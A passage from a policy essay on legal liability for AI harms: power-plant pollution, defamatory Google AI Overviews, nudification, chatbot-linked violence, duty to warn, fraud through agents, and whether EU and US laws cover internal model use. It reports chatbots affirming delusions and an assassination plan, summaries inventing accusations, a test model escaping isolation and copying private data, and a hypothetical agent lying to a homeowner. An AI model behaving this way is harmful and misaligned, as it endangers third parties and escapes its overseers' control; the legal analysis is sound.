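The two teams disagree about the amount. Qiang and colleagues estimated 216 kg an hour, about a quarter of the other estimate, from a list of the turbines, the typical emissions of each model and how much they ran. Gauld and colleagues had multiplied their satellite result by 1.78 because the same method underestimated emissions at power plants where the true figures were known. Even without that correction, their estimate would be more than twice as high as Qiang and colleagues'. Records of gas deliveries to the site fit the lower estimate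 better. Both papers are preprints. Together they provide strong evidence that the turbines caused the pollution, but the amount remains uncertain.

About 116,000 people live where Qiang and colleagues found a marked increase. Of these people, two-thirds live in Tennessee, which did not authorise the turbines, and 76% are Black. The researchers used a model to estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi, because the gases form fine particles as they travel. Using a more recent study of how pollution affects mortality would nearly double this figure, and using the higher emissions estimate would raise it further. The nearest recently active official nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 km away, outside the affected area.

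Selective catalytic reduction equipment removes most of the nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust. Only 14 of the 69 turbines had it in late July 2026, and Qiang and colleagues calculate that fitting it to the rest would prevent about 88% of the deaths. On a new turbine, the health benefits take nine or ten years to exceed the cost. The rules for temporary turbines are based on a stay of one or two years, so the equipment appears not to be worth the cost, even though the turbine will probably go on polluting somewhere else. If Mississippi counted only the harm to its own residents, the equipment would not be worth the cost even over 30 years.

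The evidence from the company's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, is more mixed. At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers analysed nitrogen dioxide levels and found that the average in South Memphis rose by only 3% after June 2024, while peak levels right around the site rose by 79%. The researchers think peak levels are a better guide to health effects, because high concentrations do more damage.

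Data centres used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, and Qiang and colleagues cite forecasts that the share will reach 9.5 to 15.3% by 2030. Colossus 1 takes about 300 megawatts from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility that serves 10 million people, according to WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution*.

The effect on household bills is less clear. Pallone writes that electricity prices are "skyrocketing", but he gives no figure for how much the Memphis data centres have added to anyone's bill. AI companies signed a pledge at the White House in March 2026 that households would not bear the increases. Turbines that bypass the grid may save local customers money, as Pallone acknowledges, but they harm the health of people living nearby.

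### Whether these harms need AI law

Copyright law applied to Anthropic's library as soon as the company copied the books. The US Clean Air Act requires permits to build and run a large power plant, whatever the electricity is for. Both laws apply whether or not a model is released and whether or not the injured person used it, so they can cover harms that rules on product behaviour miss.

Applying them can still be slow. Mississippi's regulator told the company it needed no air permits because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 under a provision that lets private citizens enforce the Clean Air Act. The US Justice Department joined the case in June and asked the court to dismiss it, partly on national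 security grounds. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October.

On 30 October she also refused the company's own request. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, so mounting them on trailers does not exempt them from the permit rules. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request to halt them while the case continues. Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026) reports that the federal government asked for permission to appeal a month later. The first turbines had arrived in August 2025, so the residents waited more than a year just to learn that their case could go ahead.

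Most internal use involves no act comparable to copying a book or running a turbine. An employee who commits fraud with a model is still guilty of fraud. But in most places, a company takes on no legal duty by giving an unreleased model control of its research, although Apollo found that some laws' definitions of "deploy" could be read to cover this. Until something goes wrong, nobody outside the company has suffered a loss to sue over. Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, by contrast, must take precautions long before they have anything to sell.

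A sceptic could reply that the documented harms are ordinary industrial ones and need no AI law. A turbine pollutes as much at a steelworks as at a data centre, and a pirated book is pirated whoever downloads it. Qiang and colleagues propose a remedy that fits this view. Their emission standards would follow each turbine from site to site, protecting the neighbours of any factory that rented one. A rule only for AI data centres would not cover an identical turbine at a steelworks, and people would dispute which buildings count as AI data centres. The Justice Department goes further and objects to enforcing the existing law through suits like the NAACP's, which it calls "overly burdensome regulation" in a statement quoted by IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

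The sceptic is largely right about turbines and pirated books. The delay in Southaven came from a dispute over whether a power plant on trailers is mobile, which a law about AI would not have settled. Rapid construction strains the old rules, but legislators can amend them directly. The argument is less convincing for stolen weights. Laws against theft apply to the thief, but they do not by themselves make the developer guard the weights well enough to protect third parties.

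The comparison with older industries is weakest for internal use, because none of them has had to control software that might run a company's own research and hide what it is doing. Internal use also has the least evidence of harm to outsiders. Someone who expects problems to appear gradually could reasonably wait for more evidence, but Stix and colleagues want safeguards first because they think a serious failure might come with no outward warning.

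## People harmed by someone else's use of a released model

Most product-behaviour rules protect users, but some protect other people, and two of these work fairly well. A German court has ordered Google to stop making false claims about two companies in its AI search summaries, and the EU now bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Rules on output have done much less for people killed or defrauded by chatbot users.

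### False statements in search summaries

Google's AI Overviews are short answers, written by a language model, that appear with the usual search results. In January 2026, a search for the name of a German publishing house and the German word for "scam" produced an Overview that began "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It also associated the publisher with firms that trap people in subscriptions. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

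On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court granted the publisher and a subsidiary most of the injunction they wanted against Google. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the written judgment. Google may have to pay up to €250,000 each time it repeats the banned statements.

Under two decades of German case law, a search engine operator that merely lists other people's pages is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, and it does not have to check the pages in advance. The Munich judges gave three reasons for not extending this protection to Overviews. Google's system had reworded the information and arranged it under its own headings. The resulting text included claims that none of the linked pages contained. And because no website had published those claims, the publishers could sue only Google.

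Google replied that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges held that a casual reader may take a self-contained statement at face value, and remarked that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to verify it. Google also cited earlier rulings that search would become unworkable if operators had to review everything. The judges accepted this for links, which people need to navigate the internet, but not for summaries, which they can do without. Google could also have compared the summary with its own sources without contacting anyone. Finally, Google argued that an update had removed the statements, but the judges thought the statements might reappear.

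The publishers could sue Google without being its customers, because their claim came from older German law on reputation. The court held that the EU's AI Act would only have let them complain to a regulator. They also had good evidence, since anyone could type in the company's name and see the result.

The remedy was still slow. The publishers complained on 2 February, Google showed a similar summary eight days later, and the injunction came almost four months after the complaint. The injunction orders Google to stop but awards no damages. The publishers also lost on two statements, one of which appeared in neither Overview. The ruling is preliminary, and the magazine Security Management reports that Google will appeal.

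Other German courts have been moving towards a similar view. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that rest on different statutes, and sees them converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its AI system tells the public. The Frankfurt court accepted this principle but dismissed the case because the summary was not false. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, so a more authoritative ruling may follow.

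In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for information that others provide. Schneier (*AI and Liability*, 2026) compares Google's AI Overviews to a newspaper article because the model rewrites its sources instead of passing them on. On that reading, Section 230 would give Google little protection. He mentions Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing Google in Ontario after an Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender.

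Schneier estimates that Google publishes 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, but even a small fraction of that number would be a lot of errors. He thinks users and people like MacIsaac would benefit if liability forced Google to make such errors very rare.

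He does not discuss one drawback. In the Munich case, Google had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true. A company that answers billions of questions may find it safest to leave out every accusation, including accurate warnings about scams. The Frankfurt decision gives true summaries some protection, but only if the operator is willing to defend them in court.

### Sexual images made without consent

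In late December 2025 the chatbot Grok gained a picture-editing feature, and users of the social network X used it to make and post large numbers of sexualised images of real women and girls. Several EU laws already applied. But the EU's main law on online platforms helps with such images only when someone shares them on a platform, as Seck and Maier (2026) explain in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*.

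Takedown rules of this kind also leave much of the work to the victim. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of the names, including those of about one in six women members. The 50 include members whose portrait or biography merely appeared beside a link to an "undressing" app, and members whose names remained only in old search records. The researchers found live fake images of eight members, all women.

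Their criticism of takedown rules does not depend on the larger number. The rules take effect after someone has made the image, and they rely on the victim to find and report it. The strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small and often offshore sites. EU law also sets no fixed deadline for removal, while the United States and the United Kingdom now require it within 48 hours.

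The EU's ban on nudification apps applies earlier, to the system that makes the image. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bars companies outright from marketing a system intended to make such images. A general image generator falls under the ban only if it lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent such images reliably and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them from it without significant technical changes.

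An output ban depends on the consent of the person in the picture, whatever terms the user agreed to, so it can protect someone who never used the product. The company can also recognise the harm from a single request, such as an instruction to undress the woman in a photograph, and block it before any image exists, even if she never learns of the attempt. A regulator can test the generator itself without waiting for her complaint. According to Euronews (2026), national authorities can also take unsafe products off the EU market.

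The ban has gaps. A generator with good safeguards may still occasionally produce a prohibited image, which would harm the victim even though the company had complied. If someone makes major changes to a freely downloadable model, its original developer may not be responsible for what the modified model can do. Shultz and colleagues want enforcement to cover the misuse of such models.

The ban also prohibits using a system to make these images, but only for a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional use. A pupil who makes such a picture of a classmate at home would therefore probably fall under national criminal law instead. From 2027, an EU directive will require every member state to make it a crime to produce such material and then make it accessible to the public, but that would not cover a picture the pupil keeps to himself.

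UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, says that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators, though one day is far too short to judge a law. The Commission seems to expect to have to work through intermediaries, because on the same day it asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, as The Brussels Times reports. An offshore site may ignore a fine, but it loses customers if they cannot find it in a search engine or app store.

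### Violence by a chatbot user

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court that December. The estate alleges that months of conversation with ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death by reinforcing Soelberg's delusions. It has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft, a major investor.

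Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal suit, and Legal Newsline's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* quotes the complaint. Adams had been upset with her son for switching off her printer, which he distrusted because it blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT allegedly told him that the printer was a surveillance device. He came to believe that his mother had tried to poison him through his car's air vents.

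OpenAI called the deaths tragic and said it designs ChatGPT to calm distressed users and direct them to real-world help, according to Storyboard18's *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability* (the headline is wrong, since nobody was shot). LifeSiteNews, a partisan site, quotes the complaint in *ChatGPT blamed in lawsuit after son killed his mother, himself* and reports that the Adams estate wants damages and a court order requiring safeguards. The estate also accuses OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing into one week before releasing the model. No court has yet tried these claims.

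In April 2026, in the most recent ruling that bears on the Adams suit, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to throw out the federal case because the state case covered the same events. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he refused because whether ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to harm someone else is a different question from whether it encouraged him to harm himself. Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame for either death. By the time of his ruling, the Adams suit had joined about a dozen others against the company in state court.

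An output rule would cover some cases of violence. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that the chatbot gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband and getting away with it. If the allegation is accurate, a rule against helping with murder plainly covers that answer. Such a rule is much harder to apply to a question about a blinking printer. Thousands of people must ask why their printer blinks, and even a wrong answer is dangerous only if the person asking has Soelberg's beliefs. The danger came from months of messages, and a filter would have had reason to block few of them on their own.

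Adams also had less evidence than the German publishers. She had no account and could not see what ChatGPT had told her son about her. Her family knew that his mental health was getting worse, but not how much he relied on the chatbot. After the deaths, Soelberg's son found videos on social media in which his father scrolled through some of the conversations. When they sued, lawyers for Soelberg's estate were still seeking the transcripts from his last days, which could show whether he ever told ChatGPT what he was going to do.

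Courts may differ on whether free speech protects a chatbot's output. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment, the US constitutional protection of speech, does not support OpenAI's defence. The Munich judges gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because an algorithm's output does not express anyone's convictions. American judges may not accept that reasoning. Even if they do, the widow would still have to prove that OpenAI is liable under ordinary negligence or product law.

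### Whether the developer should warn the victim

If a user already believes his mother is poisoning him, a model's refusal to answer his next question may not make her any safer, but someone could warn her. A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell a person about a danger someone else poses to them, and the best-known example comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told his psychologist he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he did. The psychologist had alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go, but nobody told Tarasoff or her parents. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them.

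The argument for applying a duty to warn to chatbots is that the developer may hold the only record of the threat. A warning would let the potential victim leave the house or call the police, and a company that could be sued for staying silent would have a reason to get better at detecting threats. Some companies already do part of this voluntarily. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that trained staff review the conversations of users who appear to be planning to hurt others, and may refer an imminent threat to the police.

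In the Florida case, OpenAI nevertheless says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients and meets each in person, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom are writing crime novels, joking, or angry but harmless.

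For example, suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users and that one in a million of them, 500 people, plans to kill somebody this year. Suppose also that an automatic detector flags 90% of those 500 and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 450 people who plan to kill and about 500,000 who don't, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. If human reviewers then dismissed 99% of the false flags and none of the correct ones, about 5,000 false flags would remain, and about one in twelve of the remaining flags would be correct.

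Most of the people named in those warnings would have done nothing wrong. The police would visit some of them, and some would lose the trust of a relative. The improvement from one in 1,100 to one in twelve would also require company staff to read the private conversations of half a million people. The California court faced a smaller version of this objection in Tarasoff's case and decided that saving lives justified some needless warnings. A dissenting judge replied that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that violence might increase as a result. The same could happen with chatbots, since a disturbed user who knows that the company may call his family can switch to a model that runs on his own computer.

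The duty's effect on the company would depend on what triggers it. If it applied only to threats the company knew about, the company could avoid it by not looking for them. If it also applied to threats the company should have known about, the company's safest course would be to scan everything. A narrower duty might begin when a user states a serious intention to hurt an identifiable person and a human reviewer finds the statement credible. The company could report the threat to the police instead of contacting the intended victim, who may live with the user, as Adams did.

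*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts a case in which even the narrow duty could have applied. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion on the chatbot app Replika that he was an assassin whose purpose was to kill the Queen. The chatbot answered, "That's very wise." Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. Without the missing transcripts, we cannot know whether the duty would have helped Adams. The published extracts contain delusions about her but no stated plan to kill her.

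A narrow duty would therefore probably miss some victims, but it is easier to defend than a broad one. Staff would have to read far fewer conversations, and the company would not have to report people merely for being paranoid or unwell.

### Agents that act for a user

So far the user has had to cause the harm himself, but an AI agent can send messages, place orders and make payments for him, and the people who receive them do not know what he asked for. Krook argues that agents can also commit physical crimes by hiring people through online job sites. A courier who carries a parcel for an agent may not know that it is part of a theft. The evidence for this is thin. Krook points to RentAHuman, a site where agents hire people for errands such as delivering a cold Pepsi, but some users call the site a scam, and he does not show that an agent has used it to commit a crime.

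Krook's more difficult legal case is one in which a user asks for something legal and the agent breaks the law to achieve it. The user did not intend a crime, the developer may not have been able to predict it, and software cannot be guilty of anything. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for risks that are common knowledge, and would create separate offences for developers. Strict liability for the workers is hard to reconcile with his own point that they may know nothing about the plan. Schneier takes the simpler view that whoever deploys an agent should be responsible for it as an employer is for staff. That works well when the deployer is a company with money and lawyers, but less well when it is a stranger whom the victim cannot identify.

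One EU product-behaviour rule protects the people an agent contacts. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission reads the AI Act as requiring an agent to disclose that it is an AI to anyone it deals with, including third parties. National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding, although they carry weight in practice. Even with this disclosure, the recipient may not know whether the person behind the agent is honest.

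In an invented example, a man plans to cheat Ruth, a retired teacher who has never used a chatbot. He tells an AI agent with email access that he runs a roofing business, which does not exist.

| What he asks the agent to do | Does an output rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Explain what a roof inspection covers and costs | No. Homeowners and honest roofers ask the same thing. |
| Draft a letter offering inspections after last week's storm | No. It looks like ordinary advertising. |
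| Make a certificate with a real trade association's logo | Probably. A request to forge a certificate is suspicious by itself. |
| Email Ruth and her neighbours and answer their replies | No. In the EU the agent should disclose that it is an AI, but the business still looks real. |
| Tell Ruth that her roof may collapse unless she pays £4,000 today | Only if he admits that nobody inspected it. Otherwise it reads like an urgent warning. |

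The rule applies most clearly to the forged certificate, which he can make himself with ordinary editing software. Ruth's evidence is an email and a bank statement. The instructions that would prove the fraud are in an account she cannot open, and she may not know which company holds it.

An output rule would work better if the man ran a real roofing firm and had only asked the agent to fill his calendar, and the agent invented the danger of collapse to win the job. The lie would then have come from the model, and a rule against deceiving third parties would cover it without anyone having to guess the user's intent. Ruth could also complain to a real business.

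To stop the dishonest version, the provider would have to connect the man's requests by analysing everything he does on his account. That would expose honest customers to the same kind of surveillance as a broad duty to warn would. The man could also evade this analysis by using one company's model for the letter and another's for the emails, so that neither company sees the whole fraud.

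## When legal duties begin: release, internal use or training

Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were open to the public when they caused harm, so there was no question whether the companies' duties had begun. When a company is still testing a model or uses it only in-house, that question must be answered first, and a case can fail because the duties had not begun. The main laws on this question are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The two American statutes expressly mention internal use. The EU Act does not, and whether it applies depends on how one reads a few phrases in its opening articles.

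### Who and what the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus the software, tools and connections that let people use it. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a company that places a system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU, wherever the company is based. For general-purpose models, point (a) mentions only placing on the market. Points (b) and (c) add anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, and companies elsewhere if someone in the EU uses their system's output.

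*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) gives the fullest argument that these provisions cover internal use. Pistillo also co-wrote Apollo's report on the dangers of internal use, so he already had a view on the subject. In his example, a foreign developer runs an automated research system abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe. Point (c) could cover that developer even though the system itself stays outside Europe.

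Whether point (c) would help a victim is less clear. If the architect whose drawings a test model deleted lived in Lisbon, her lawyer might argue that the model's commands were output used in the EU. That argument stretches the word "used", since nobody in Lisbon asked for the commands.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company has "specifically" built and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The Act does not define such research, and a developer could describe most of its laboratory work that way. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, taking "specifically" and "sole" to exclude any model that also has another purpose. He also relies on Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research.

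He draws the line between the two by analogy with REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. The exemption would therefore cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that helps to build the company's next product.

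Pistillo himself points out several weaknesses in the analogy. Scientific research can be done on an enormous scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A method that researchers discover out of curiosity may soon be used in a product. Because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", a company might claim the exemption for a research-only system built around an ordinary commercial model.

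OpenAI's research model from the Hugging Face attack could fall inside or outside the exemption. The company's statement that it never meant to release the model favours the exemption, but the persistence and teamwork it trained into the model would also be useful in products. It is also doubtful that the July test took place under "controlled conditions".

Article 2(8) is a more direct obstacle because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as the period before any kind of deployment, so the exclusion would end when staff start using the system for their work. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act describes the exclusion as covering research, development and prototyping before release on the market. Under that wording, a prototype could stay outside the Act for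 as long as the company kept it in-house. But a short FAQ is a poor guide to a disputed clause, and the Article itself mentions putting into service as well as placing on the market.

Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act would not cover a test that a company runs before anyone starts using the model. He adds that nobody has settled which stages of development the exclusion covers, so it might include all of a model's training or only part of it. Under Article 2(8), the Act does still cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission explains that an authority must approve the plan before a company tests a high-risk system in those conditions. This requirement probably would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI meant its test to run in isolation, and it is hard to describe a test that reaches the real world by accident as testing in real-world conditions.

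### "Placing on the market" and "putting into service"

The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends with one of two events defined in Article 3. The first is placing on the market, which means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time (Article 3(9)). Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays (Article 3(10)).

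Most people would take that to mean giving access to someone outside the company. Pistillo suggests a wider reading that would also cover giving a model to the company's own staff for business purposes. He cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, which defines a commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and another EU regulation, under which commercial activity includes use in a trader's own business. He has doubts about this reading because it would make the two phrases mean almost the same thing. His doubts are justified, since legislators usually intend different terms to have different meanings.

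Article 3(11) supports him much better. It defines putting into service to include supplying a system for the company's "own use" in the EU, so no customer is needed. On a natural reading, a developer that gives its engineers in Dublin an unreleased coding agent has put a system into service. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion.

However, being covered by the Act brings few duties by itself. According to the Commission's questions and answers, companies can develop and use most AI systems without additional obligations under the Act. The strict rules for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a medical treatment, and do not normally cover a coding agent. The duties most relevant to a frontier developer, such as evaluating the most advanced models and keeping them secure, come from the rules for models. For models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing them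 on the market.

### When an internal system brings its model within the Act

Recital 97 treats a company's own model as if the company had placed it on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

Pistillo's argument for covering internal models relies on this recital. The models that developers find most useful in-house are usually general-purpose. A model can do little alone, so the company connects it to code, data and computers, and it becomes part of a system. When staff in the EU begin to use that system, the company has put it into service for its own use. Under the recital, the model is then covered too, and the model duties begin. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on the company's general-purpose Gemini models, is one such system. The company has used it to improve its data centres, its chips and the training of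 those Gemini models.

Pistillo adds that under any other reading, the Act would oddly cover a weak, specialised system that a company uses in-house but not the most capable ones. He acknowledges that this might fit a law whose duties are lighter for general-purpose models than for systems.

Recital 97 also exempts a company from the model duties when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exception only in a footnote. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include use for internal processes in their list of ways to place a model on the market, along with others such as offering it through an API or an app.

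Pistillo quotes that example to support his view but leaves out the condition, given in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that the internal process must either be essential to a product or service for third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so the condition is likely to matter more in practice than the broader reading.

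This condition is easy to apply to some uses. A model that summarises staff meetings is outside the Act. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot, as Claude now does at Anthropic, is probably essential to a service. A model that designs its own successor is harder to classify, because the product it contributes to does not exist yet.

The part about people's rights creates a different problem. If a duty to take precautions depends on whether harm has occurred, a company cannot know in advance that it has the duty. OpenAI's agents copied private data from a Hugging Face user's account, which affected someone's rights, but OpenAI learned of it only afterwards. It would make more sense for the duty to depend on whether the model's access and abilities make such harm likely.

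A developer could also object that if Article 2(1)(a) leaves out models a company merely puts into service, Recital 97 cannot add them. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law, but they cannot override its articles. Pistillo relies on this rule himself when he rejects a broad reading of Recital 109, which seems to excuse anyone who uses a model for scientific research. His best answer is that Recital 97 only explains what placing on the market means, which the EU's Court of Justice allows recitals to do.

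Another problem is that the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could say that its in-house model is still a prototype. Pistillo would presumably answer that a model stops being a prototype when staff rely on it.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarised an earlier version of his analysis and listed the lack of wording about models as one of three possible objections. In the latest version he names two main objections and thinks Recital 97 largely closes this gap. He still calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. The case for coverage is good where an internal model keeps a commercial service running, and much weaker for an experiment by a few researchers.

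### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act's model duties. OpenAI has signed it. For the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic risk", signatories must assess and reduce the risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before the model reaches the market. They must also re-evaluate a model at certain points, such as when they increase its computing power or give it access to new tools. The duty to report serious incidents also applies throughout the lifecycle.

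Signatories must write the most informative document, the Model Report, only when they place a model on the market. It gives detailed evaluation results and describes what the model can do. Kwon and Casper point out that, for a model that stays in-house, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Regulators might therefore know how a company says it handles dangerous models without knowing whether it has one.

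Signatories also set their own risk levels and decide how much risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could treat its own offices as a low-risk environment and apply weaker precautions there, which would have been a mistake in the July test.

The two models in that test could fall under different rules. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on sale the same month, so if it sold Sol in the EU, the lifecycle duties plausibly covered Sol's testing. But the Code applies only to models that the Act covers, so OpenAI may have owed no duty under the Code for the research model unless Recital 97 applied.

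This gives developers a reason to call a model a prototype. The effect is limited, because few companies can be sure that they will never release a promising model. If they later decide to release it, the lifecycle duties will have covered the earlier work, and it is hard to do a risk assessment for a training run after it has finished.

### California and New York

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Kwon and Casper found that the two laws' provisions on internal use are nearly identical.

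Both laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. California's definition excludes access given mainly so that an outsider can help develop or evaluate the model, so giving a testing contractor access does not count as deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. Internal use, however long, does not trigger that requirement.

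Large developers have separate duties for internal use. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also send California a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the state in writing.

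Neither statute defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees using a model, the amount of computing power, the length of time or how much the company depends on the results. These measures can conflict. Only a few people at OpenAI used the research model, but the company started tens of thousands of agents for the July test, nearly all of them apparently copies of that model. OpenAI could also argue that a test is not "use" at all. A regulator could settle what "extensively" means by issuing guidance with a numerical threshold, and any reasonable threshold would be better than none.

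Quarterly summaries may also arrive too late. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, but Pistillo cites a more recent METR estimate that companies' internal models are about two months ahead of their public ones on average. If a company starts to use a model in-house just after sending one summary, the next may arrive when the model is already on sale. Quarterly summaries are therefore more useful for models that stay in-house for a long time.

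New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to file a statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years. California has no such register and has to work out for itself which companies its law covers. New York's register identifies the companies but not the models they run internally, and the Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

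A narrow definition of deployment can make a broad disclosure duty hard to enforce. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that does not comply. The bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that never releases its model. The department would also have to know that a model existed before it could request this material.

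### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the bill with the EU rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stood in January 2026, and found the same three gaps in all four. First, it is often unclear whether internal use brings a model under the rules. Second, companies assess their models at particular moments, but an internal model may change continuously. Third, regulators depend on the company to tell them which internal models exist and what they can do.

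Kwon and Casper's study is a reading of legal texts. They do not describe a method or discuss the limits of their comparison. They also did not examine how companies comply, and could hardly have done so for SB 53, which had only just taken effect. Their account of the EU Act relies on Pistillo's earlier memorandum, and they thank him for his comments, so their agreement with him should not count as independent support. New York finalised its act after they wrote. The study is most useful for showing what the rules leave to a company's discretion, because readers can check that against the texts.

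Their main example is a model that changes between reports. A company assesses an internal model in January. Through February its engineers train the model further every day, connect it to more tools and change how staff use it. By March it may be much more capable. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the company to state when a change to a model is large enough to need new disclosures, but the company chooses the criteria. If it judges each change separately, none may be large enough.

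For example, suppose that a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks in January, and that the company promises a new disclosure whenever a single change adds at least five percentage points. If each working day's changes add half a point, the model solves 40% of the tasks after 40 working days. The total gain is four times the disclosure threshold, but no single change comes near it. The regulator finds out from the next quarterly summary, if the company mentions the gain there, and the summary need not include the test results.

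A better rule would compare the current model with the version the company last assessed. The gain would reach five points every ten working days, so the company would make four disclosures in the 40 days. Reporting each day's changes would mean 40 disclosures, which a small state office would probably not read.

The EU's Code has a similar weakness. A company that has filed a Model Report must update it when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. The Code is more specific than the American laws because it gives examples of such changes, such as access to additional tools. But the company still makes the judgement, and it may prefer to treat the changes as a series of small ones that don't require an update.

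Kwon and Casper suggest that companies could keep continuous records that regulators may inspect. This would suit a model that is never released, and it would preserve evidence in case something went wrong. But the records would be useful only if someone could understand them. METR's researchers needed an AI model to help them read the transcripts of a single incident, and few regulators could do that kind of review every week.

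### Comparing the possible triggers

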